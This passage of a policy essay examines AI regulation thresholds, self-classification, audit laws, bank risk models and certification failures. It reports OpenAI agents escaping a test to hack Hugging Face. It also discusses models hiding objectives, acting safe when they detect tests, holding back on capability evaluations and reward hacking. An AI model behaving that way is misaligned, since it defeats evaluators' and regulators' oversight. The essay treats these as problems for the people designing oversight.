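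| Time since the line was drawn | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations falls below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes about 25 months. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. To cover the same level of ability in December 2026, California would have to lower its threshold to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at the faster rate, close to the EU's original threshold.

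Some of this drift may be harmless. If the worry is that attackers will have better hacking tools than defenders, a model that led the field in 2025 is less alarming once defenders have a stronger one. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon, however, remains just as useful for that purpose after a better one comes out. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations doesn't account for this difference.

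This can happen without bad faith. Anthropic has commercial reasons to train efficiently, and nothing in Kaplan's disclosure suggests that it chose its training runs to stay below a legal threshold. But a company could do that, and from the outside its models would look much like those of a company that had become more efficient.

The same threshold can also cover too many models. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written and that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that it would eventually cover much smaller startups. Sacks has a point, because as chips get cheaper, smaller firms can afford training runs that only the largest companies could afford in 2023. A fixed threshold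 can cover ordinary models that took a lot of computation to train, as well as miss capable ones that took little.

### What happens to a model below the line

The EU AI Act handles drift better. A general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations is not presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act lists criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of individual and business users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is safe enough to be an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

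This still depends on the Commission noticing. Developers must notify it when a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, but no one has to report a surprisingly good model trained on less. Developers of most general-purpose models below the threshold do have lighter duties, such as documentation, so those models aren't wholly invisible.

In California, no official can designate a model that falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. From 2027, the Department of Technology must report annually on whether the definitions still fit, as the Carnegie Endowment explains, but only the legislature can change them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold will be too high by a factor of 36 after a year's wait for a report and another for a bill. Illinois has the same threshold and the same problem. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules faster than a legislature can pass a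 law, but it can't ordinarily use that power to change a statutory definition.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the choices that will shape California's policy for years. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still unclear. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks them. This is a sensible plan for a legislature that knows it lacks evidence. But the state gathers evidence mainly about the models it covers, so a badly set threshold also reduces what the state learns about where the threshold should be.

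SB 53's second threshold, which determines which incidents developers must report, has already missed one. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This threshold depends on the kind of incident rather than a count of operations. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident when it results in death or bodily injury. Other kinds of incident also count, including a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but a break-in at another company that hurts nobody doesn't fit easily into the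 list. The legislature limited the loss-of-control category to the harm it feared most, which leaves out near misses that would warn of that harm.

OpenAI has since asked California to tighten the law, although it opposed the state's earlier attempt at an AI safety law in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security.

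### Measuring something else

Spending thresholds have the same weakness as computation thresholds, because a given ability costs less to develop as efficiency improves. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill's figures don't fall as costs do.

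In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as a more direct measure of a model. It measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means a better model, however few operations its training took, so the measure also captures progress from efficiency gains. Developers would agree on a series of loss limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

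Kaplan welcomed the idea and then showed why loss can't serve as a limit by itself. His figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, compare loss with scores on an index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
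| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show the same effect on a smaller scale, with almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

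Loss has become a less useful measure without anyone gaming it, because it measures one stage of training and progress has moved to another. Kaplan also warned that once a number becomes a limit, developers have a reason to improve whatever the number leaves out. A limit on pretraining could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score rather than do the task. He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors stationed inside companies. This combination is harder to game than any single number, but it requires the judgement calls that people hoped to avoid by measuring computation.

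Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the state government that would allow it to cap how much computing power a company devotes to having AIs do AI research. The recommendations are not yet law. Such a cap would limit an activity as it happens, so regulators wouldn't need to predict a model's danger from its training. But the cap would still weaken over time, because efficiency gains would let companies do more research each year with the same computing power.

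### A provider classifies its own product

For most of the uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, computation plays no part. The Act has a list of sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing, and a system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) contains an exception. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it does one of four things:

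- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A program that finds duplicate job applications fits the first description fairly well. A program that extracts each applicant's qualifications for a recruiter is harder to place. The provider can say the program only prepares the file, but if recruiters never look beyond the extract, an applicant can be rejected because of something the program left out.

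The Act does limit the exception. A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. A provider therefore can't use the exception for software that scores applicants on their likely job performance, even if it calls the software preparatory.

A provider that uses the exception must write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. It doesn't need approval before selling. The authorities can re-examine the classification later, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for these systems. The saving per provider would be small,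 and without registration outsiders wouldn't know that there is a classification to question.

Providers may well misclassify their systems in good faith. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under drafts of the Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly place the other 40%. A provider in that 40% can avoid the cost of the high-risk rules without lying, by resolving each doubt in its own favour, and a regulator who reads the file later will find a reasonable argument in it. Boeing's rating of a hazard on its 737 MAX airliner raises a similar problem, since the rating helped determine how much scrutiny followed.

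### New York City's hiring law

New York City has more experience than the EU with letting companies decide whether an AI law applies to them. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor compare how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

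The law covers only a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules narrow this to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several is not covered. The employer decides this itself and doesn't have to tell anyone.

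In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit results. The students found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

Those figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some presumably didn't use such software, others used it in ways the rules exclude, and others ignored their duties. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart when an employer posts no audit. The law also gives employers a reason not to publish an audit. One that shows a disparity may help a rejected candidate sue, while the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500.

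An active regulator could have investigated the empty pages. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received two. The Comptroller's auditors placed test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, and 75% did not reach the right place. The agency had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

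The gap between one and 17 is the more telling result because different examiners reviewed the same companies. "Potential" is a fair qualification, since the auditors couldn't settle every case from outside. Still, the agency had no obvious interest in undercounting. It seems to have failed through a lack of expertise and effort, and its failure left self-interested employers with little to fear.

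### Banks that rate their own loans

Bank regulation has the best measurements of what happens when a company rates its own risks, because loans eventually default or get repaid. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and regulators require more capital for riskier loans. Basel II, an international agreement that European countries introduced from 2007, let large banks use their own supervisor-approved models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

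*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, studies this change in Germany using data on individual loans. Banks moved their lending to the new system in stages, so one bank would have some loans under its own models and others under the older, standardised rules at the same time. This allowed an unusually clean comparison. The recession after 2008 hit both groups of loans, so the recession alone could not explain a difference between them.

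The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or five to ten defaults per 1,000 borrowers. Loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often than loans made under the old one, yet had lower capital requirements.

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under their own models, which suggests that their loan officers knew these borrowers were riskier, even though the figures sent to the regulator implied that they were safe. An honest mistake could explain a low estimate of risk, but it less easily explains the higher rates.

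In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos separated error from self-interest by studying large loans in the United States that several banks fund together. Each bank estimates the same borrower's chance of default, so differences between the estimates can't come from the borrower. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, the differences reached as much as 1 percentage point, enough to raise the typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

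Random errors would not depend on how badly a bank needs a favourable answer. The study can't show that anyone lied, since a bank short of capital may choose the more optimistic of two defensible methods. The effect for the regulator is the same either way, because the banks least able to absorb losses understate their risks most.

The percentages in these studies describe banks and don't transfer to AI, but the mechanism probably does. AI developers are also harder to catch. A bank makes thousands of loans a year and learns how they turn out, whereas a catastrophe from an AI model would be rare and perhaps unprecedented. Usually only one developer rates a given model, so nobody can repeat Plosser and Santos's comparison with companies' safety ratings of their own models.

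### A floor under the company's own estimate

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed to limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The bank calculates its risk twice, once with its models and once with a standard formula that regulators wrote. The total from its models can't count as less than 72.5% of the total from the formula.

A bank with €100 billion of loans, all counted in full under the standard formula, needs €8 billion of capital at a requirement of 8%. If its own models estimate half as much risk, it would need only €4 billion, but the floor raises that to €5.8 billion. If the models were wrong and the true risk required €7.2 billion, the floor would cut the shortfall from €3.2 billion to €1.4 billion without anyone having to prove that the bank cheated.

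If the bank's models are right, it holds €1.8 billion more capital than its loans require. Worse, once the floor applies, switching to safer borrowers doesn't reduce the capital it must hold unless the standard formula also recognises them as safer. The bank may even prefer riskier borrowers in the same category, since they pay more interest and require no extra capital. A floor protects against self-interest but makes capital requirements less accurate, and the burden falls mostly on honest banks with good models.

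Computation could serve as a similar floor for AI. Every model trained with more than a certain number of operations would get a basic outside evaluation, and the developer's own tests could add safeguards but never remove that minimum. The EU's presumption of systemic risk already works somewhat like this. The floor would still go out of date like any other threshold, so it would need to be lowered regularly as training became more efficient.

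*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies more of the Basel framework to AI that companies use internally. It proposes multiplying a model's effective training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. Both factors are measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry, so the scale changes as those models advance. Controls would tighten gradually as the score rises, which gives companies less incentive to stay just below a single threshold.

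The factors need honest estimates, however. A model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and an autonomy factor of 0.8 scores 3.6 × 10²⁵ if its reach is 0.9, but only 4 × 10²⁴ if somebody puts the reach at 0.1, so one judgement can reduce the score ninefold. To address part of this problem, Mehta proposes a minimum reach factor for highly capable models, so that a company can't bring the score near zero by keeping the model in a test environment. He also has a government coordinator recalculate the score when the reach changes. He calls some of the scheme's weights illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the scheme against real incidents.

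### A line the government keeps secret

Under Executive Order 14409, the government, rather than the developer, chooses the test. It sets the threshold using classified benchmarks, which are standard tests whose contents it keeps secret. A developer can't train a model on the secret questions, or choose an easier test after learning how the model performs. Secrecy also makes sense for security, because a detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid could help somebody attack one.

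Secrecy deals with the developer's self-interest but makes drift harder to see. Anyone can read the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's statute and argue, as Sacks and Kaplan's readers have, that it no longer fits. Outsiders can't check whether a classified benchmark's questions still resemble real attacks, whether its pass mark has moved, or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out what a model can do. They also can't tell whether two companies with similar models got the same treatment. Officials have less at stake than the developer in any one result, but they have interests of their own, such as keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones.

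Officials could fix some of this without revealing the test questions. They could publish how many models crossed the threshold each year, release old questions once they no longer pose a danger, and let outside experts with security clearances examine the tests.

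## Certificates issued before there is a sound standard

Someone has to examine the systems above a threshold, whoever set it, and the examination often ends in a certificate. A careful certifier states only that a system met a particular standard on a particular date, as far as the certifier's checks could tell. Many readers forget these limits and remember the certificate as saying that the system is safe.

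The limited statement can be true even if the product is dangerous. The standard may not exist yet, or may be so vague that almost anything meets it. The certifier may have checked the company's paperwork but not what the product does. The certificate may cover only one version of the product, or one way of installing it, while buyers assume it covers them all. The company may also have changed the product since the certifier's visit.

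*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

### How much a certificate should raise confidence

Suppose 80% of the AI systems on sale are safe, and a certifier's test passes 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 760 of the 800 safe ones pass, and so do 120 of the 200 unsafe ones. A buyer who chooses a certified system therefore has about an 86% chance (760 out of 880) of getting a safe one, only slightly better than the 80% chance from choosing at random.

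If only 10% of unsafe systems pass, the certified group contains 760 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, and confidence rises to about 97%. Safe systems pass both tests at the same rate, so the difference comes entirely from how often unsafe systems fail. Certifiers may not know that figure, because measuring it would require systems already known to be unsafe.

| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a certified system is safe | Unsafe systems per 1,000 certified |
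|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 200 |
| 60% | 86% | 136 |
| 30% | 93% | 73 |
| 10% | 97% | 26 |
| 1% | 99.7% | 3 |

In the top row, unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, so the certificate is worthless however much work went into it. With the 60% test, a buyer would learn more from a failure than from a pass, since only a third of the systems that fail are safe. But companies advertise their passes and don't disclose their failures.

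The table also assumes that every company applies. When certification is voluntary, companies with doubtful products may want the certificate most. Suppose that 320 of the 800 safe systems and 160 of the 200 unsafe ones apply. With the 60% test, 304 safe and 96 unsafe systems get certificates. Only 76% of certified systems are then safe, compared with 83% of uncertified systems, so a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified one. With the 10% test and the same applicants, 95% of certified systems are safe.

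The economist Benjamin Edelman found something similar on the web. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compares websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with sites that didn't. Edelman judged trustworthiness by ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spyware and spam. About 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained among complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise just because shops want seals and hobby pages don't. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which vetted applicants more strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites.

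TRUSTe's seal covered only privacy practices, which was probably less than visitors assumed. A site could follow its own privacy policy exactly and still distribute spyware. Edelman's result therefore partly reflects lax certification and partly reflects visitors who thought the seal covered more than it did. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission also accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it did them every year. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

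### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. Under the EU rules of the time, TÜV examined PIP's quality system and the design file for the implants. The file named a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

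According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV's inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A British expert group under Sir Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the National Health Service, concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. It found no evidence that the gel caused long-term harm to health.

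A company willing to falsify its records passes a records inspection about as often as an honest one, so for this kind of fraud TÜV's check was close to the top row of the table. Chemical analysis of a few implants taken from the shelves would probably have helped, while more records inspections would have done little.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it should have inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year because she had not shown that TÜV had any such evidence.

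In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court held that a notified body can owe patients damages if it neglects its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. Courts in two countries, working from the same European directive, thus reached different results on whether TÜV had done its job. Patients had taken the CE mark as evidence of what was inside the implants. The EU has since rewritten its medical-device rules and made unannounced inspections compulsory.

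### The Grenfell Tower certificates

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. It also examined in detail the certificates that had helped them sell these products.

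The cladding panels, made by Arconic, had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or, as they did at Grenfell, fold them into box-like "cassettes" and hang these on rails. Tests in France in 2004 and 2005 showed that the cassettes burned far more fiercely than the riveted panels. Arconic concealed those results from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products. The BBA wrote in its 2008 certificate that the panel "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", and drew no distinction between the two forms.

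Honest test results would have solved only part of the problem. Class 0 was a British rating based on small-scale tests of a material's surface, and it gave little idea of how a whole wall would burn. The government had reason to know this from a large-scale test it commissioned in 2001, in which panels with the same kind of core burned violently even though they met Class 0. Officials didn't publish the results and left Class 0 in the official guidance. A builder who asked for a Class 0 panel, and got one with an accurate certificate, could still have covered a tower in dangerously combustible panels.

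Most of the insulation was RS5000, a plastic foam from Celotex that failed a large-scale fire test in early 2014. For a second test, Celotex added fire-resistant boards where sensors measured the temperature, and the foam passed. The inquiry found that staff at the testing laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, were complicit, and the test report did not mention the boards. LABC, an organisation for local-authority building inspectors, then issued a certificate that made the foam sound suitable for tall buildings in general. Even a fair pass would have applied only to the exact combination of foam, cladding and fixings tested, and Grenfell had different cladding.

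The tower also had a small amount of K15, a foam made by Kingspan. K15 had passed a large-scale test in 2005 as part of one particular wall. Kingspan changed the foam the next year, and the new version did badly in later tests. The company kept using the 2005 result to sell it and withdrew the report only in 2020. In 2009 LABC had wrongly certified K15 as a material of limited combustibility.

The manufacturers lied, which limits how far the lesson applies to an honest AI developer. But certifiers exist partly to catch companies that lie, and these certifiers repeated manufacturers' statements that they could have checked. The inquiry criticised the BBA for a lack of rigour, which it linked to the BBA's need to keep customers. It also criticised the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which had accredited the BBA, for relying too much on the organisations it assessed to be candid.

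### What an AI management certificate covers

The best-known certificate in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider the effects on people, keep records, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or list abilities that a model must not have. The organisation chooses which of its activities the management system covers, so a buyer has to read the certificate's scope to find out whether it includes the product.

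Groves and her co-authors, who work at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. Several complained that ISO/IEC 42001 was too vague for two auditors to apply it the same way, and that it often requires only that a process exist. An AI auditor said a company could satisfy some criteria with either almost no effort or an enormous amount. The interviewees also saw only a loose connection between good procedures and safe products.

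That is a fair criticism of how people use the certificate, though less so of the standard. A company that assigns responsibility for risks and follows up on faults is presumably safer to deal with than one that doesn't, so the certificate is some evidence about the company. But it is weak evidence about any one model, and a reader who treats it as certifying that a model is safe makes the same mistake as PIP's customers.

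ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations to the earlier standard. Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT that the new standard was meant to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), cites the newness of the market as a reason for specific rules on the competence of certifiers' staff.

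Certifiers issued certificates before the newer requirements were in place. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, gave certifiers some rules to follow, but they had no agreed rule on how much an auditor needs to know about AI. Certificates of this type normally run for three years with yearly check-ups, so certifiers have a chance to apply the newer requirements to companies they certified under the older ones.

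### Europe's standards arrive in pieces

In the EU, a standard can have legal force. When the European Commission accepts a "harmonised" standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees must overcome this presumption, so where the standard has a gap, the law may go unenforced.

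The AI Act depends on such standards to turn phrases like "appropriate" accuracy into requirements an engineer can test. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write them, missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. To save time, they agreed to an exceptional procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft does well in its public enquiry, the bodies will skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. National members can still object during the enquiry, but the bodies may publish a standard they already know has faults.

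EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission had published its decision on it.

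The standard on managing risks is not ready. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft went to enquiry in May 2026 and lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, also lists the trustworthiness framework as still in development. An assessor can therefore use EN 18286 to check that a company has a procedure for managing risks, but has no finished European standard for judging whether the procedure is any good. TÜV worked in the same order at PIP, checking the quality system first and the product later, if at all.

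The European Union responded by postponing the duties. Those for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said that standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities were all running late. The delay leaves people without the Act's main protections in hiring and credit for another 16 months, but companies won't have to prove compliance with requirements that nobody has spelled out. By contrast, the signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

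The postponement also enlarges an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years under the exemption. It would also have a reason to limit improvements, because a significant design change would make all the new requirements apply.

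An AI system can become more dangerous even if its design stays the same. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that linked several copies of an existing language model to carry out multi-step plans. Nobody had audited the model for that use, because nobody had foreseen it. A certificate issued the year before would still have described the model accurately, but it would not have covered this new use.

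### What tests of behaviour can't show

Better-written standards won't help if no test exists for the property that matters. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no such test exists for the gravest risks. Evaluators mostly give a model tasks or questions and watch what it does. That works well for showing that a model has an ability or for measuring bias, but it can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals.

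A model with a hidden objective could behave perfectly whenever it detects signs of a test. Evaluators who see only behaviour would then get the same record from it as from a model with no hidden objective. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help them tell the two models apart.

If half of the unsafe models recognise the stricter test in the table and act like safe ones, that half would pass 95% of the time instead of 10%. Overall, 52.5% of unsafe models would then pass, and the chance that a certified model is safe would fall from 97% to 88%. The certifier would see nothing unusual in the results and would still believe the chance was 97%.

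Testing for dangerous abilities raises a similar difficulty. A low score can come from a weak model, a weak test, or a model that is holding back. Evaluators can improve a weak test with more time and skill, but the model's answers alone can't rule out that it is holding back.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and conclude that governments increasingly count on evidence that outside evaluators can't produce. This part of their argument is weaker because they checked only four of the 21 against the original text, and at least one of those four demands less than they suggest. SB 53 doesn't make a developer prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Their point about what tests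 can establish doesn't depend on the survey.

Evaluators are cautious about their own results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to generalize from test results to other situations. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations are getting less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents, because each step adds new sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

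If a model makes no serious error in 1,000 test conversations, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. With 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow about 300,000 serious errors. Even this bound holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, which they aren't if users do something the testers didn't think of.

The tests still have some value. Mallen told NPR there is now pretty strong evidence that when current AIs cheat on a task, they aren't doing it to serve a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Both may be right, but evidence can shift a careful reader's opinion a good deal and still fall far short of what a certificate implies.

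One way forward is to look inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu describe experiments with linear probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught between 95% and 99% of strategically deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If a certifier could achieve the 95% rate for whole models, a pass would raise confidence from 80% to nearly 99%. It is far from certain that one could, because the rates are for single answers in prepared scenarios. Probes also learn from examples that researchers have labelled as deceptive, so they may miss kinds of deception that nobody has labelled.

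Outside evaluators also rarely get the access that probes require. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a verifier reruns the developer's internal evidence inside a sealed computing environment. The developer and verifier can't lower the pass marks by agreement, and the verifier publishes the result even if the evidence doesn't hold up. They think this is feasible now for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models, which worry people most.

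They accept that a developer could train a model to show the right internal pattern without that pattern affecting the model's behaviour, which would replace one fragile claim with another. They would therefore combine three kinds of internal evidence. If the pilot failed, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims. They would also change their minds if evaluators who look only at behaviour began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release.

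Seth and Sankarapu argue that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a medical device can fail, and that AI has no comparable limits yet. This is their answer to the common objection that aviation and medicine get by with imperfect tests. The PIP case supports them. The fraud lasted for years, but a laboratory test of one fraudulent implant could have exposed it, and no laboratory can test a model's objectives in this way.

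### Can certification start early?

Some of the practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed would adopt imperfect standards now, because sound tests may take a long time to arrive and standards tend to improve with use. Others feared that even a short period with inadequate standards would turn assurance into a symbolic exercise and discredit the people who do it. The two camps disagreed about New York City's law on auditing hiring software. Critics pointed out that the audits measure bias but not accuracy, so a program that rejected applicants at random would do well. Supporters replied that the law at least got employers used to the idea of an audit.

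There is also a commercial argument for independent certificates. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compare the AI market to a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad and so won't pay extra for a good one. A developer that spends heavily on safety then gets little in return. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors could use independent certificates to decide which companies to reward. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the certificates to be based on what happens to people after a system is in use, and not just on test scores or internal procedures.

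Car safety shows that an early, imperfect scheme can mature. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, released its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars. Volvo earned four within months, and in 2001 Renault earned the first five. The organisers have tightened the tests repeatedly since then, which they could do because a crash test measures something close to what buyers care about and because everybody could see which cars did badly.

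An AI certificate could improve in the same way only if some applicants failed and the public found out. Certifiers would also need to learn what happened to the systems they approved. That is realistic for hiring software, where errors are frequent and an auditor can count them. It is much less realistic for catastrophic risks, where certifiers can't refine a standard by comparing disasters caused by certified and uncertified systems. For those risks, they would have to learn from near misses and from deliberate attempts to fool their own tests, such as planting a hidden objective in a model to see whether assessors find it. These exercises would also let them estimate the share of unsafe systems that pass, a figure missing from most certificates.

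Somebody would have to keep the standard up to date. Manheim and colleagues call the current practice of producing fixed AI audit standards harmful, because the standards multiply, contradict each other and go out of date within a year or so. They propose a permanent board that would continuously revise audit methods, like the bodies that maintain accounting rules. Certificates would then need to show the versions of the standard and the system on the front, and expire when either changed materially.

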